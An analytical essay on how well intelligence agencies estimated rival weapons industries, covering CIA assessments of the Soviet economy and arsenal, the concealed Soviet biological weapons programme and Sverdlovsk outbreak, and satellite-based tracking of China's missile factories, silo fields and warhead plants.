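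In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, defended its record. He showed that CIA reports had described a failing economy since the mid-1970s, and that many of these reports had been public from the start. He also quoted a group of outside economists who reviewed the agency's work for a House committee in 1991 and found it hard to believe that anyone who had read its annual public reports could have thought the Soviet economy was booming.

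This is a good answer to the charge that the CIA missed the decline, but a weaker one to the charge that it overestimated the size of the economy, because analysts can be right about growth and still wrong about the level. The House committee's economists had themselves criticised the scale the agency used to compare Soviet and American performance. Noren calls the agency's growth forecasts remarkably accurate, but he compares them with its own later estimates of growth, so a mistake common to both would not show. The dispute continued into 2018, when *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* again examined whether the critics were right.

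Oil is a more concrete test of how well the CIA could forecast an industry. In March 1977 the agency predicted that Soviet output would peak by the early 1980s at 550 to 600 million tonnes a year and then fall sharply. Output was 603 million tonnes in 1980 and 624 million in 1987 and 1988. The CIA was right about the technical problems in the oilfields, which eventually reduced production. But it underestimated both the reserves and Moscow's willingness to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. A rival forecasting arms production would face the same difficulty, since a determined government can keep an industry growing for years after outsiders expect it to stall.

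### What became known after 1991

Later Russian statements allow a comparison for a few items. The table's figures for tanks, warheads and highly enriched uranium are from Shlykov. His later figures for warheads and uranium come from Mikhailov, a former Soviet atomic energy minister, as the *New York Times* reported in 1993. Shlykov doesn't give a source for his tank figures.

| What analysts estimated | American estimate | Later figure | Ratio |
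|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in stock | a little over 50,000 | 64,000–68,000 | about 0.74–0.78 |
| Nuclear warheads | 30,000 | 45,000 | 0.67 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 500–600 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes | 0.42–0.50 |
| Military share of the economy | 11–13 percent (early 1970s) | 20 percent (Gorbachev, 1990) | 0.55–0.65 |

All four estimates were too low, but this is partly a result of what Shlykov chose to compare. He was arguing that the Americans had not exaggerated Soviet arms production, and he left out weapons purchases after 1976, which the CIA had overestimated. The warhead ratio is fair only if both figures count the same thing. Shlykov writes of warheads the Soviet Union had produced, and the number produced over several decades would be larger than the number in stock at any one time.

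The tank figures are for stocks, and Shlykov gives no Soviet figure for output. He quotes a Pentagon estimate that Soviet factories built 17,350 tanks from 1974 to 1982, or about 1,900 a year. At that rate, the tanks missing from the American estimate of the stock would have taken seven to nine years to build. But American analysts may have estimated output correctly and missed how many old tanks the Soviets had kept in storage.

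In the late 1980s, the Soviet government had still not published how many tanks it had when Germany invaded in 1941. Shlykov complained about this in his article *И танки наши быстры* (Our Tanks Are Swift) and estimated the number from scattered official figures. According to Soviet sources, factories had built 1,861 tanks of the newest models, which made up about 9 percent of all Soviet tanks. That implied a total of at least 20,700. The true figure was about 23,000, so the ratio of his estimate to the true figure was 0.90.

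Some weapons may have escaped notice altogether. General Nikolai Kravets, who had worked on Soviet missile procurement for 30 years, told Hines that NATO never had names for two early programmes to build mobile ICBMs. One of them ended after a missile exploded in a 1968 test. But Kravets could not have known everything that NATO knew, and these were development projects, which need far fewer factories than building a deployed force does.

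The military share of the economy remains the least certain item. Gorbachev said in April 1990 that it was 20 percent. The chief of the General Staff put it at more than a third in 1991. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former General Staff analyst, said 40 percent in an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Other Russian politicians later gave figures of 70 or 80 percent for the defence industries.

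Shlykov points out that none of these people gave statistics to support their numbers. According to the state planning agency, the defence industry employed 9.5 million of the country's 130 million workers in the late 1980s and owned 6.4 percent of its productive capital. Adding about 5 million people in the armed forces brings the total to roughly 11 percent of the workforce. The 40 percent figure is therefore hard to believe, unless it also includes much of the steel, power and transport that civilian industries supplied.

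Shlykov argues that the largest Soviet preparations for war were in basic industry, where the government built far more capacity than a peacetime economy needed. He would count much of that capacity as part of the military burden. The Soviet Union made 4 million tonnes of aluminium a year, but weapons factories used no more than a quarter of the rolled aluminium, and some of the rest went into kitchen utensils. If the aluminium plants were part of a military programme, they were in full view but would not have appeared in any military budget. The size of the burden therefore depends on definitions as well as facts, and no later discovery could settle it completely.

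### Why uranium was harder to estimate than tanks

The American error was proportionally much larger for uranium than for tanks. Tanks are large and stay outdoors much of the time, and armies assign them to units in standard numbers. An analyst who can identify the units can estimate most of the tank count without seeing every tank.

Enrichment plants use machines inside a building to separate the lighter uranium atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. Satellite images cannot show how well the machines work or how far they enrich the uranium, and the same kind of plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

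Enriched uranium also takes up very little space. It is about 19 times as dense as water, so 1,200 tonnes has a volume of about 63 cubic metres, roughly the size of a cube with four-metre sides. It has to be stored in separate pieces to prevent a chain reaction, but even then it would need much less room than 64,000 tanks. Errors in estimating annual production also build up over decades, and analysts have few chances to correct them because, while armies put tanks in parades and lose them in battle, enriched uranium mostly moves between guarded buildings.

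The American estimate of Soviet uranium was 600 to 700 tonnes too low. At 10 to 20 kilograms for a simple bomb, the amount assumed in the estimates for North Korea, this would be enough for 30,000 to 70,000 bombs. The Soviets did not build nearly that many extra warheads, but anyone who used the American estimate to calculate the largest arsenal they could build would have set the limit far too low.

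Warheads were probably easier to estimate than uranium but harder than tanks. Analysts could count the silos, submarines and bombers that carried long-range warheads. They had less evidence about spare warheads in storage, or about warheads for short-range missiles and guns that could fire either nuclear or ordinary ammunition.

### Soviet estimates of American industry

The United States was much more open than the Soviet Union, but according to Shlykov, Soviet analysts still greatly exaggerated what American industry could produce in wartime. Pankin (2011) writes that GRU leaders had Shlykov set up a think tank in the mid-1980s to assess NATO's military and economic strength, so he had good reason to know the analysts' work.

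In April 1991 Shlykov told Hines that General Krivosheev, who was in charge of mobilization at the General Staff, had claimed that American industry could build 50,000 tanks and 50 ballistic missile submarines a year within a few months of mobilization. Shlykov said that most Soviets really believed this. In his 2006 essay, he put more of the blame on his own service, the GRU. He wrote that it had regularly reported on the supposedly huge mobilization resources of the United States and its allies, but he did not repeat the tank figure.

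Nobody can calculate an estimate ratio for this claim, because the United States never mobilized its industry for a war with the Soviet Union. But both numbers look far too high. According to figures in Shlykov's earlier article, American tank production took three years, not a few months, to rise from 331 in 1940 to its wartime peak of 28,497 in 1943. According to the Pentagon, American factories built 6,400 tanks from 1974 to 1982, or about 700 a year, so production would have had to rise about 70-fold to reach 50,000. The claim about submarines was even less plausible, since American shipyards had built two ballistic missile submarines in those nine years.

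Soviet generals may have found such numbers easier to believe because of their country's history. The Soviet Union lost almost all its pre-war tanks and aircraft within months of the German invasion, and survived because its factories replaced them. In 1942 it built about six times as many tanks as Germany with about a quarter of the steel. Soviet planners had also based their mobilization system on an American model in the late 1920s. The generals may therefore have assumed that American car plants in the 1980s were as ready to make tanks as Soviet tractor plants were. If so, they were mirror-imaging, as American analysts had done when they misjudged Soviet bombers.

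Shlykov calls the supposed American capacity "a decisive factor" in the constant growth of Soviet arms production. He argues that Soviet generals did not feel superior to NATO, although they had many more weapons, because they expected the West to outproduce them soon after a war began. They therefore wanted a very large stock of weapons in peacetime and enough reserve industry to match American output in wartime. The government built oil refineries to supply fuel that tens of thousands of tanks and aircraft might one day need. It also kept fertilizer plants running largely as a base for ammunition production, while heaps of unused fertilizer lay beside the railways in the rain.

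Sergei Blagovolin, who had worked on Soviet assessments of American mobilization, also recalled an estimate of 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year, according to a summary by The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. His account makes it more likely that the figures circulated among Soviet planners, but it is not fully independent of Shlykov's, because both men spoke to the same research project and may have heard the numbers from the same people. Krivosheev met Hines in December 1990 and offered to discuss industrial mobilization, but the record of their meeting contains no tank figure.

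The effect on Soviet planning is harder to establish, because Krivosheev and Shlykov both had reasons to exaggerate. In 1991 the General Staff was trying to get money for its mobilization base, which gave Krivosheev a reason to make American industry sound formidable. Shlykov was deputy chairman of the Russian republic's defence committee, which was refusing to pay for any more weapons, so he had a reason to make the General Staff sound foolish.

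Other Soviet officials explained the high output without mentioning American factories. Lapunov said that the government rewarded arms makers for fulfilling the plan and keeping production steady, whether or not the General Staff needed what they made. Kravets complained that when two design teams developed competing missiles, the armed forces usually ended up with both. As a result, the Soviet Union had 12 types of ICBM, while the United States had three. Boris Strogonov, a former Communist Party official who had overseen the defence industry, said that factories kept making obsolete missiles because the industry had too much influence. On this evidence, the exaggerated estimates probably did more to justify high production than to cause it.

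The General Staff was also willing to suppress inconvenient findings. In 1973 Tsygichko's institute calculated that Soviet nuclear strikes on NATO airfields would badly contaminate Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. He told Hines and colleagues that the chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, ordered him to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but the General Staff classified the findings so highly that army commanders kept planning exercises without them. An inflated estimate of American tank production could have survived there for years, especially as only a war would have tested it.

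Shlykov writes that in November 1997 Russia's Defence Council discovered that the country's main legal document on industrial mobilization was still the 1986 plan. The plan included supplies for the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that had dissolved six years earlier.

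## The Soviet biological weapons industry, hidden until 1989

American analysts underestimated the Soviet stock of enriched uranium by about half, but they never doubted that Soviet plants were making it. They were much less sure about biological weapons. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, no Western government could prove that the Soviet Union had an industry making them, and none knew how big it was. This industry is the strongest known case of a large weapons industry whose size and purpose stayed hidden from rivals who were looking for it.

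The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and other states. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a final text without it. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed.

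### Biopreparat and its cover

The programme began in 1928, and its older institutes belonged mainly to the Ministry of Defence. To expand it, the government created Biopreparat in the mid-1970s, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013), based on the 2012 history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, list about 45 Biopreparat sites. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 sites and an island test range for the whole programme, including the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives nearly 50 sites under civilian cover and five military sites.

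A review of the 2012 book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the programme's total staff at 65,000. That was a very large number for this kind of work, but less than 1 percent of the Soviet defence industry's workforce. The CIA's estimates of military spending were far too rough to reveal the programme.

Biopreparat protected its secret with layers of cover stories. The outermost story was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work really was civilian. Employees with a higher clearance were told that the institute was developing defences against biological attack, which the treaty allowed. Only those with the highest clearance knew about the offensive work, and at one institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its documents and communications, and even Communist Party papers referred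 to the programme only as "Special Problems".

Many scientists probably guessed the truth anyway. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone barely weaned could have failed to understand what the work was for.

Much of the industry was meant for a future war. At least seven or eight plants were reserve capacity and might make little or nothing for the military in peacetime. Together, they could begin producing thousands of tons of material within a year of an order.

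### The right island

American intelligence had looked at the programme's main test site long before Biopreparat existed. *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article Lexow and Hoptman wrote for CIA officers in the 1960s, describes how a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch pointed to Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, in a 1951 report. Analysts searched Soviet publications on the area's fishing, weather and geology and found almost nothing about the island.

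In 1957 high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings on the island, with barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled work area and five outlying sites that each had a tower. Because of the Hirsch report, photo interpreters immediately suspected biological weapons, but they then noticed details that did not fit. The island had no proper airstrip, the apparent measuring grids were small and unlike those at known test grounds, and people seemed to be living on a smaller island directly downwind. Even after new photographs in 1959, the interpreters were confident only that the site was military.

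Lexow and Hoptman concluded that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive programme. They argued that an advanced one should have come to light since the war, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programmes had. But the first guess had been right. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the island became a test site for biological weapons in 1936, closed during the war and reopened in the 1950s.

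Roland Inlow had been right to doubt the missile gap on similar grounds. But a lack of evidence meant much less for a biological programme, which could be large and still leave few traces that an outsider would recognise.

By the 1970s, American satellites were photographing a suspect institute in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. According to Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a sales page for copies of declassified files, photo interpreters saw tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens, sentries and double fences. A livestock vaccine plant might have looked much the same, apart from the heavy security.

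### The dispute over Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the first reports to that October, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt wrote of a germ accident with thousands of deaths. A CIA report from the same month, based on an émigré's account, put the deaths at 40 to 60, which was much closer.

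After more reports appeared, analysts went back to the satellite pictures and intercepted communications from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the suspect military site, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. This evidence had been in American files for months, but nobody recognised its importance until they learned from the rumours which place and date to check.

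The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records the conclusions of a committee of American intelligence agencies that reviewed the case in March 1980. The members agreed that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak. All but the State Department also thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but thought there was too little evidence of current production.

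The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical of the American explanation. Most of the intelligence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Washington was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson and other investigators found unsubstantiated. In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in three American cities. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible", but a CIA report the next month was subtitled "The Deception Continues".

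Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind just before the outbreak. Animals had died further along the same line.

This evidence showed where the anthrax came from, fifteen years after the accident, but not why it was there. Meselson's team estimated that at most a gram had escaped, which could have come from defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much and too much for defensive research. The accident had also exposed an old military institute, not Biopreparat. Afterwards the Soviets moved the site's production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and the United States did not learn the full extent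 of that plant until an American team visited in 1995.

### An accurate outline in 1985

American analysts had worked out roughly how the programme was organised four years before any insider defected. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a joint memorandum by several agencies, describes secret research institutes scattered across the country that would keep only small quantities of material. The Soviet Union would not need large stores because civilian microbiology plants, chosen and equipped in advance, could switch to military production within days or weeks when needed.

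This closely resembles the system of reserve plants that Leitenberg describes. The memorandum's declassified pages do not give the number of weapons sites or workers, although the censored ones may. The analysts admitted they could not firmly connect the research to the tests they had observed. They were right about a hidden industry, but they also treated the use of yellow rain as an established fact, and that charge did not hold up.

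### Pasechnik, the inspections and Alibek

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat's size and work, and the British shared this with Washington. The Spectator (1993) first made his name public in January 1993, and quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister who called the programme "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union".

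In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) traces the Soviet reaction through papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official. In December 1989 officials decided to keep saying that the outbreak at Sverdlovsk was natural. The Foreign Ministry suggested a little more openness in January, but the defence minister objected and the ministry backed down within a week. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading summary of the programme. When a Biopreparat official brought the written reply to the protest to a deputy foreign minister, the deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

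The Soviets began preparing for foreign inspectors before Pasechnik left. In November 1986 the leadership was discussing biological weapons because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring on-site visits. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, and to keep the rest of the programme. Destruction did not begin until late 1989.

American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing, and they left more suspicious. Pasechnik had already told their governments what Biopreparat was, which gave the visitors an advantage over inspectors who arrive knowing nothing.

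Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were true, and that spring he admitted it publicly. In April he banned the programme by decree. In September Russia formally admitted to Britain and the United States that it had broken the treaty, and promised access to its military biological sites. That autumn Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States. He had run one of the largest production plants, so he knew more than Pasechnik about manufacturing.

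Outsiders later gained regular access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites through foreign aid programmes to convert them to civilian work. The talks on military sites ended in 1996, and the three main military institutes were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

### Why photographs were not enough

Satellites could count missile silos because each silo was a distinctive structure, in a fixed place, with one purpose. Biological weapons plants were harder to identify because they had legitimate civilian counterparts, and some did civilian work too. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that even the research overlapped, since doctors and weapons designers need to know many of the same things about a disease. Biopreparat's institutes were real laboratories that did some pharmaceutical work, so even a perfect photograph of one would not have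 shown that it also worked on weapons.

The quantities were also small. A biological weapons programme can keep a small stock and multiply it when war approaches, whereas a missile force grows by adding missiles, each of which needs a site. Much of the programme's peacetime strength therefore lies in laboratories and reserve plants. The 1985 memorandum made this point about storage.

The Soviets also didn't have to leave any finished weapon in the open. They planned to use medium bombers, which had other duties and looked no different from the outside. Carus (2014), reviewing the 2012 history, notes that it describes only two types of weapon, and finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme produced so little. Either the weapons effort was surprisingly weak, or some of it is still secret.

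### What an insider could add

Human sources could say what the work was for, but most would have been of little use. If 30 of an institute's 4,200 employees had the highest clearance and defectors were a random sample, nearly a hundred people would have had to defect for an even chance that at least one had that clearance. Others might have guessed the truth, as Domaradskij thought, but a guess is easier to deny than a firsthand account. The émigrés and doctors who talked about Sverdlovsk had mostly passed on hearsay, and Meselson was right to want better evidence. Pasechnik could provide it because he had run an institute.

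Pasechnik's account was also easier to check than a photograph was to interpret, because he could name organisations and sites that the British and Americans could then ask to visit. Alibek, who had held a different position in the programme, confirmed much of it. Yeltsin admitted the violation, and Katayev's papers later showed that Soviet officials had discussed the cover-up among themselves.

Defectors can be wrong, too. Alibek later spoke of intercontinental missiles with biological warheads. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had any, and the Maryland slides point out that Alibek had not mentioned them in his debriefings.

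### Was it really a secret?

American agencies suspected a Soviet programme from the early 1950s, thought one probable in 1980 and described its organisation in 1985. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the treaty throughout the 1980s. This evidence suggests that the Soviet Union hid the programme's existence poorly.

The programme's size was a much better-kept secret than its existence. Wampler and Blanton judge that even the Reagan administration's accusations understated the problem, and Washington did not learn how large Biopreparat was until nearly 18 years after the decision to expand. Nobody can calculate the ratio of estimated to actual size, because there was no good early estimate and the true figures are still uncertain. Zilinskas writes that all the Soviet documents from the time on the offensive programme remain classified, and that most of what historians know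 comes from Biopreparat's scientists, whom the military did not trust with its plans. He could not find the word "biological" anywhere in the two volumes from John Hines's project, which interviewed Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s, so it seems that nobody raised the subject.

The programme's military purpose is still unclear. Leitenberg cannot say whom the Soviet armed forces meant to attack with these weapons, or under what circumstances.

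The agencies' earlier suspicion also deserves only limited credit, because they were just as sure about yellow rain. While they had only suspicions, Moscow could deny them. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested about Sverdlovsk six or seven times without success. Better information did not bring quick results either. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and both men kept denying it.

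Soviet officials accused the United States of hiding a programme of its own. American agencies had encouraged this belief by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that secret offensive work was continuing, although it had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers went on telling Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were doing the same work. Senior intelligence officials probably knew this was false, but people lower down had no easy way to check. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed programme, but a believer could attribute that to good American security.

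## China's missile factories and silo fields in satellite images

A field of missile silos in an empty desert is much harder to disguise than the Soviet biological weapons industry, which could pass for civilian research. Since about 2020 China has been enlarging its missile factories and its nuclear forces, and private researchers have followed much of the work in commercial satellite images. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, call the new silos and mobile-missile bases the largest expansion of the Chinese nuclear arsenal ever. China has never published the size of that arsenal, so analysts have almost nothing so far to check the estimates against. They can mostly just compare the estimates with each other and look for contradictions.

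### CNN's survey of 136 sites

The broadest public study of the factories is CNN's *‘A new arms race’*, from November 2025. Its reporters looked up the subsidiaries of China's two big state-owned missile makers, CASC and CASIC, and searched government notices for their building projects. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province by a CASC academy known for solid-fuel rockets, and others gave its size and rough location. The reporters then found the exact site in satellite images, which showed that builders had begun to put up blast walls like those at other missile plants.

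In this way CNN identified 99 sites linked to missile manufacturing. It also examined 37 bases of the Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates its land-based missiles, and measured the new buildings at each site year by year. Between early 2020 and late 2025, 65 of the 99 production sites and 22 of the 37 bases expanded, 64 percent of the total. They added more than 21 million square feet of floor space, about 2 million square metres. The production sites grew almost twice as fast in the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as they had before.

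The new floor space is good evidence of a build-up, but a poor guide to how many missiles China makes. Some of it is at bases and at research and testing centres, which produce no missiles. CNN did not publish the sites' total floor space in 2020, so nobody can turn the 2 million square metres into a percentage increase. CASC also builds China's main space rockets. For the sites with few visual clues, CNN claimed only that at least part of their purpose was connected with weapons. As with Soviet tank plants, floor space does not show how busy the factories are.

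Experts told CNN that the new buildings could lead to exponential growth in production, but the measurements are not enough to establish a growth rate. The Pentagon estimated in December 2024 that the Rocket Force's supply of missiles had grown by 50 percent in four years, a rate that would double it in nearly seven years. But that estimate is of the stock of missiles rather than production, and many of the new buildings were too recent to have added much to it.

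Aircraft factories raise the same problem. In a February 2026 talk, *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China’s Military Build Up*, Dahm (2026) showed more than 8 million square feet of new manufacturing space at Chinese aircraft plants. Dahm, a former US Navy officer, thought China would have the capacity to build 300 fighters a year from 2027. He conceded that some of the space might go unused, but seriously doubted that output would be below 250. At the Chengdu plant, the new halls are consistent with existing estimates of 100 to 120 J-20 fighters a year but don't confirm them. The old Shenyang plant looked much the same from above even as it began building a new type of fighter, the J-35.

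### How researchers found the silo fields

Until 2021 China was known to have about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles, plus a handful for tests and training. On 30 June of that year, *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos In Its Western Desert* (Warrick, 2021) reported that researchers at the James Martin Center had found 119 nearly identical construction sites near the city of Yumen. According to Kristensen and colleagues, work on the new fields had begun in March 2020, which was about 15 months before the public report.

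The images had probably been available for most of that time. Planet, the company that took them, had more than 200 satellites and claimed to photograph all the land on Earth every day. The researchers also needed a reason to look at that stretch of desert and a way to recognise what they saw.

The second part was easier because China had already built silos for training. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* described at least 16 under construction near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. The builders there worked under inflatable domes, and identical domes stood at Yumen. The federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* said the matching domes suggested that the projects were connected, but did not prove that the same work was going on underneath.

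The domes made the next field much quicker to find. Work near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, seems to have started in March 2021, and Korda found it about four months later, in July. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* reports that domes then covered at least 14 sites and that builders had prepared the ground at 19 others. From these 33 sites and the regular spacing between them, Korda and Kristensen predicted about 110 silos. Their 2026 count for Hami is 110. The same team made the forecast and the later count, but silos are easy to count. Forecasts of a build-up are rarely this accurate. This one worked because China laid out the whole field on a grid before it had built most of the silos.

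Analysts found a third field, near Yulin, later that summer. Together the three fields have 320 silos, and China is building another 30 elsewhere for its older liquid-fuel missiles.

The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in Good Authority in the summer of 2021 that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, had "probably" known about the fields long before the private researchers did. They noted that the government has better satellites, and that Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter within days. It might have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher policy towards China. Their inference is reasonable, but no official has said when American intelligence agencies first noticed Yumen. The Pentagon's public reports had mentioned since 2018 that China was considering silos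 for its newer missiles, which shows that American officials expected something of the kind.

Analysts had been studying the silos for almost five years before anyone publicly reported the scale of other construction in the region. Republic World's *'Never Seen Anything Like It'*, a Reuters report from May 2026, describes two large octagonal installations that China had built over the previous six years in the desert southwest of Hami, about 140 and 230 kilometres from the silos. The same region contains more than 80 launch pads, along with bunkers, airfields and railheads. The pads could serve mobile missiles or air-defence batteries. The analysts Reuters consulted could suggest possible purposes for only some of the other structures.

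### Counting launch vehicles in Beijing

Finished launch vehicles are much better evidence of output than floor space. The DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam, and launches from a six-axle truck. The Beijing Xinghang Electromechanical Equipment Factory assembles these trucks and parks them outside. In *China expands DF-26 launcher inventory*, Biggers counted 59 of them in a radar satellite image from 9 September 2024. He concluded from other images that the factory had assembled at least 72 during 2023 and 2024, enough for two brigades of 36.

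Another radar image, taken at 10 p.m. on 14 December, showed only 26 trucks. Biggers, in *PLARF likely taking delivery of DF-26 launchers*, inferred that the Rocket Force had probably collected the other 33. The factory's assembly areas were quiet by then, and had been nearly as quiet in 2022, when monthly images mostly showed a single truck. The plant therefore seems to have worked in batches, with almost no visible output in one year and dozens of trucks over the next two. CNN found that a Beijing site involved in making the DF-26, perhaps this one, had grown by nearly 50 percent since 2020, but nobody could have worked out the pattern of production from that figure.

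The truck count also helps explain the Pentagon's count of DF-26 launchers, which was 250 in both 2023 and 2024, while the trucks were accumulating in Beijing. The Federation of American Scientists had thought this figure probably included vehicles at the factory. Biggers thought it covered only launchers assigned to units, because he had seen so few vehicles at the factory in 2022 and had identified seven DF-26 brigades, which would have 252 launchers at 36 each. If he was right, the 72 new trucks would bring the total to about 320, assuming none replaced older ones. The Pentagon raised its figure to 300 in its 2025 report.

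These two estimates agree fairly well, but the method depends on the factory leaving its products in the open. A larger hall or prompt delivery would have hidden most of the trucks. Dahm believes that China now assumes someone is always watching from space, and that it may sometimes leave things outside to get people talking. He was discussing two prototype fighters seen outside the hangars at a remote test base, but the same could be true of missile launchers, which are meant to frighten an enemy.

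The number of trucks is also a poor guide to the number of missiles, because crews can reload. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists 550 DF-26 missiles for the 300 launchers. Each missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that China has assigned about 100 nuclear warheads to the DF-26 force.

### The plants that make warhead parts

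Nuclear warheads are not kept in the open, so researchers have to study the plants that make their parts. Renny Babiarz, a specialist in satellite imagery, examined half a dozen important sites for Open Nuclear Network and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (2025), a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, gives his main findings.

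One site, near Pingtong in the mountains of Sichuan, is the only Chinese plant that researchers have publicly linked to making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. In about five years, new fences more than doubled its secured area, and builders worked in at least ten places. Analysts believe that workers at Zitong, also in Sichuan, make the high explosives that compress the pit and start the nuclear reaction. Babiarz found a new building there of 430,000 square feet (about 40,000 square metres), which he thinks could be for assembling and handling warhead components.

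The researchers identified these sites by matching unusual structures with old government documents and academic papers. Zitong has dome-shaped chambers for test explosions and a tube about 600 metres long that simulates blast waves. Very few civilian factories need either, so the analysts can be fairly confident about what kind of work goes on there. They know much less about how much the sites produce. Babiarz said that the expansion could mean China is building more warheads or modernising the ones it has. The Times of India's *China's secret nuclear expansion* reports that Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist who reviewed the findings, told reporters that the expansion of the plants was visible but the number of warheads was unknown. Some of the changes might be safety improvements.

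The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had been producing warheads more slowly since 2024, although construction at the plants continued. If so, anyone who used the construction to estimate output would have expected production to speed up. A factory may have to slow down while builders enlarge it, or it may be preparing for orders several years away.

The New York Times' *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* notes that the Canadian government supported this research. The newspaper bought its own satellite images of the sites and showed them, along with Babiarz's reports, to other nuclear experts. This was a useful precaution because outside experts can check a roof or a fence in an image much more easily than an estimate of warheads.

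### How many silos hold missiles?

An observer can count the 320 new silos to learn how many missiles China could put in them, but not how many are there. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China had loaded at least some of the silos, and in 2025 that China had "likely loaded more than 100", or about a third of them.

Kristensen and colleagues tried to confirm this with images from several commercial satellite companies. They found no widespread loading operations at any of the three fields, but cautioned that China may still have loaded some missiles. Crews could have done so between images. The Pentagon counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including mobile launchers, but only 400 missiles, which also suggests that at least 150 launchers are empty.

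Even a finished silo may not work. In April and May 2024, more than 30 silos at Yumen had camouflage structures over them that were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. Kristensen and colleagues connect these structures with American intelligence reports from early that year, which said that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. China was probably repairing or replacing the lids. An analyst could have read the 2023 images correctly and still counted silos that could not launch a missile as ready for use.

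China may also intend to leave some silos empty. When researchers found the fields in 2021, James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert, suggested that they might be part of a "shell game". If China secretly moved 30 missiles among 120 silos, an enemy would have to attack all 120 to be sure of destroying every missile. A rival who assumed that every silo held a missile would overestimate the force by a factor of four. China would have reason to welcome this mistake, and so to let satellites see the silos.

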